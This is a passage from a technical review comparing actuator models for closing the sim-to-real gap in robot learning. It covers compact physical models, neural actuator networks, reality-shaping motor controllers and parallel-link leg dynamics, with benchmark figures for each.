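The test-stand network did worst, probably because its data came mostly from steady speeds. A model with three fitted numbers was almost as accurate as a network with about 1,200. The difference of 1.2 milliradians is less than a tenth of a degree and much smaller than the variation in each model's error. The last row fits the torque to the test recording itself, so it isn't a usable model, but it shows that both kinds of model missed something real. None of the networks received any history, so they couldn't represent hysteresis or a gradual lag.

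The three-number model took about 1.4 minutes to fit with either gradients or an evolutionary search. Gradients did help with the networks. Fitting one with gradients took two minutes, compared with 46 for the command-correcting network.

The team's walking test used another robot, miniPi, and only compact models. One policy trained with the simulator's default joint properties and the other with fitted inertia, friction and damping. In ten runs of seven seconds each, the default policy travelled 1.12 metres on average and turned 109 degrees off course. The fitted policy travelled 1.64 metres and turned 27 degrees, which is 46% farther with 75% less deviation. The baseline was weak, since neither policy had dynamics randomization and the default values were not tuned to the robot. The test therefore shows the benefit of fitting three joint properties instead of leaving them at their defaults,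 but not the benefit of using networks.

### NeuralActuator and cheap servos

NeuralActuator also trains through a differentiable simulator, but its network is much larger, with 1.42 million parameters. It is for low-cost servos, in which friction, backlash and heating change the relation between current and torque. It takes in a history of commands, joint motion, motor current, supply voltage and temperature, and predicts torque, the force on the robot's hand and whether a motor is degraded.

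Dou and colleagues collected about 95 minutes of data on an OpenManipulator-X arm while it copied an identical arm that a person moved by hand. Only 34 minutes were free movement. The rest involved known weights, force sensors or a joint restricted by rubber bands. Over ten simulated seconds, the model's average joint errors were around 3 degrees.

That doesn't show whether the torques are right, so the team trained another version on a Franka arm, which has torque sensors. The predictions differed from the sensor readings by 0.50 to 0.98 N·m on average, while the real torques reached up to 30 N·m. This is useful evidence that fitting to motion can recover torque, though the Franka is a much better machine than the servos the method is meant for.

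On the cheap arm, policies that used NeuralActuator picked up and placed an object in 37 of 40 trials (92.5%), compared with 32 of 40 (80%) without it. Both sets of policies learned by copying human demonstrations, but those with NeuralActuator also received its force estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actuator model. Using NeuralActuator for reinforcement learning would be harder, because the simulator would also have to generate realistic motor currents and temperatures.

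### Making the real motor match the simulated one

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change the robot instead of the simulator. They train policies with a simple simulated joint, then program the real motor drivers to make the physical joints move in the same way:

simulated inertia · acceleration = Kp · (q_target − q) − D · v + outside torque

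The controller at each joint calculates 500 times a second how the simulated joint would respond to the policy's target. A feedforward term supplies the torque the real motor should need to follow that motion, and a feedback term corrects any remaining error. A disturbance observer then compares the torque sent to the motor with the torque needed to produce its measured motion. If the motor received 5 N·m but its motion required only 3 N·m, friction or a load must have taken up the other 2 N·m, and the controller adjusts the current to compensate.

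The team tested this on a servo with a 99:1 gearbox, and then on a seven-joint arm whose hand traced a figure of eight. The table shows how far the real motion was from the simulated motion.

| Controller on the robot | Single joint | Hand position |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 0.049 rad | 37 mm |
| Hand-tuned PD | 0.033 rad | 4.7 mm |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.0026 rad | 2.6 mm |
| The same with a disturbance observer | 0.0018 rad | 1.3 mm |

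They also tried ASAP, which learns corrections to the policy's commands from real recordings. It narrowed the reality gap, but the corrections grew large and destabilised training, and the robot did little better than with its factory controller. In further demonstrations of reality shaping, a wheeled robot climbed a slope and a humanoid walked forwards. The humanoid's training also randomized friction and joint gains, so its success doesn't show what reality shaping achieves alone.

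The simulated joint must be fairly slow so that the real motor can follow it. For the 99:1 servo, the team chose a stiffness of 30, a damping of 3.46 and an inertia of 0.1, which give a bandwidth of about 1.8 Hz. The humanoid's values give about 3.2 Hz. At 25 Hz, the servo's simulated joint reproduces only about 1% of an alternating target, so a policy gains little movement from rapid switching. The policy could still set a distant target to get a large acceleration. If the real motor then reaches its current limit, it will no longer match the simulator. The single-joint test used only a gentle swing with a period of 2.5 seconds, so it provides little evidence about behaviour near that limit.

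Contact may cause another mismatch. The disturbance observer can't distinguish friction from a push by the ground, so it resists both, whereas the simulated joint gives way to the push. How much this matters for walking is unclear.

Reality shaping also needs more access to the hardware than PACE does. Engineers have to set the motor current directly and run their own controller at the driver, which many commercial robots don't allow. They need only rough values for the motor's torque constant, inertia and damping. But the method assumes that each joint has a constant inertia, which is reasonable when a high gear ratio makes the motor's own inertia dominate, but poor for the low-ratio motors on most newer quadrupeds, where the inertia changes with the leg's position.

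### Physical constants or neural networks

Several of these studies compare compact models with networks on the same robot and task, with mixed results.

| Test | Compact model | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, walking | PACE | ANYbotics network | Equal |
| Z1 arm, throwing | Friction, damping and inertia | UAN | Network better |
| Go2, second simulator as the target | Fixed joint properties | Torque correction | Network better |
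| ROKI-2 motor, ten-second prediction | Two gains and inertia | Network without history | Network slightly better |

Only the first two involve policies on real robots. The comparison on the Z1 was uneven because UAN received 100 ms of history while the compact model had no delay term, although Fey and colleagues list lag among the arm's main problems. PACE fits a delay, but nobody has compared it with UAN on the same robot.

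Hysteresis is the best reason to use a network. PACE's constant friction term produces only a simple form of it, in which the torque jumps by a fixed amount when the joint changes direction. But PACE did as well as a network on ANYmal, which also has harmonic drives. This may be because walking at 1 m/s is less demanding than throwing, or because ANYmal's drives can measure torque through their springs and correct for some of the friction before it affects the joint.

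Compact models need less data, and less varied data, than networks. PACE's equation limits the joint behaviour it can represent, so 20 seconds of slow swinging was enough data for walking, which involves much larger loads. A network has no such limit and needs examples of most situations that the policy will enter. On the hydraulic quadruped described earlier, networks trained on 20 seconds of walking performed much worse than a formula with four constants. A compact model can also be wrong outside its data, as ANYmal's missing battery limit showed, but an engineer who knows about the limit can add it to the model directly.

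Constants are also easier to check than a network's weights. A joint with ten times the friction of its neighbours probably has a mechanical fault, which would not be visible in the weights. But the constants shouldn't be read too literally, as the inflated inertia of Tytan's hip shows.

For a robot with no torque sensors, the sensible starting point is therefore a compact model with a delay term. If the simulated joints still deviate consistently from the recorded motion, a small network can learn the remaining torque. UAN is a better starting point when the joint has strong hysteresis and the task uses its full power.

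Both kinds of model help little if they treat connected joints as separate. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a quadruped leg in which a linkage connects the knee to its motor. That motor's angle is the sum of the hip and knee angles, so moving the hip alone turns both motors. Each motor has an inertia of 0.0162 kg·m² at its output, so the hip has to accelerate a combined motor inertia of 0.0324 kg·m², but a standard simulator includes only 0.0162. Accelerating the knee also produces a torque at the hip, which the standard simulator leaves out.

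PACE could compensate for the first error by raising the hip's inertia, but it has no term for the second. A network that handles one joint at a time doesn't receive the other joint's acceleration. Hong and colleagues added the missing terms and the measured inertia of the linkage, which reduced the joint position error by 81% in a test of the leg. When the robot walked in circles, the reality gap fell from 17.3% to 9.9%.
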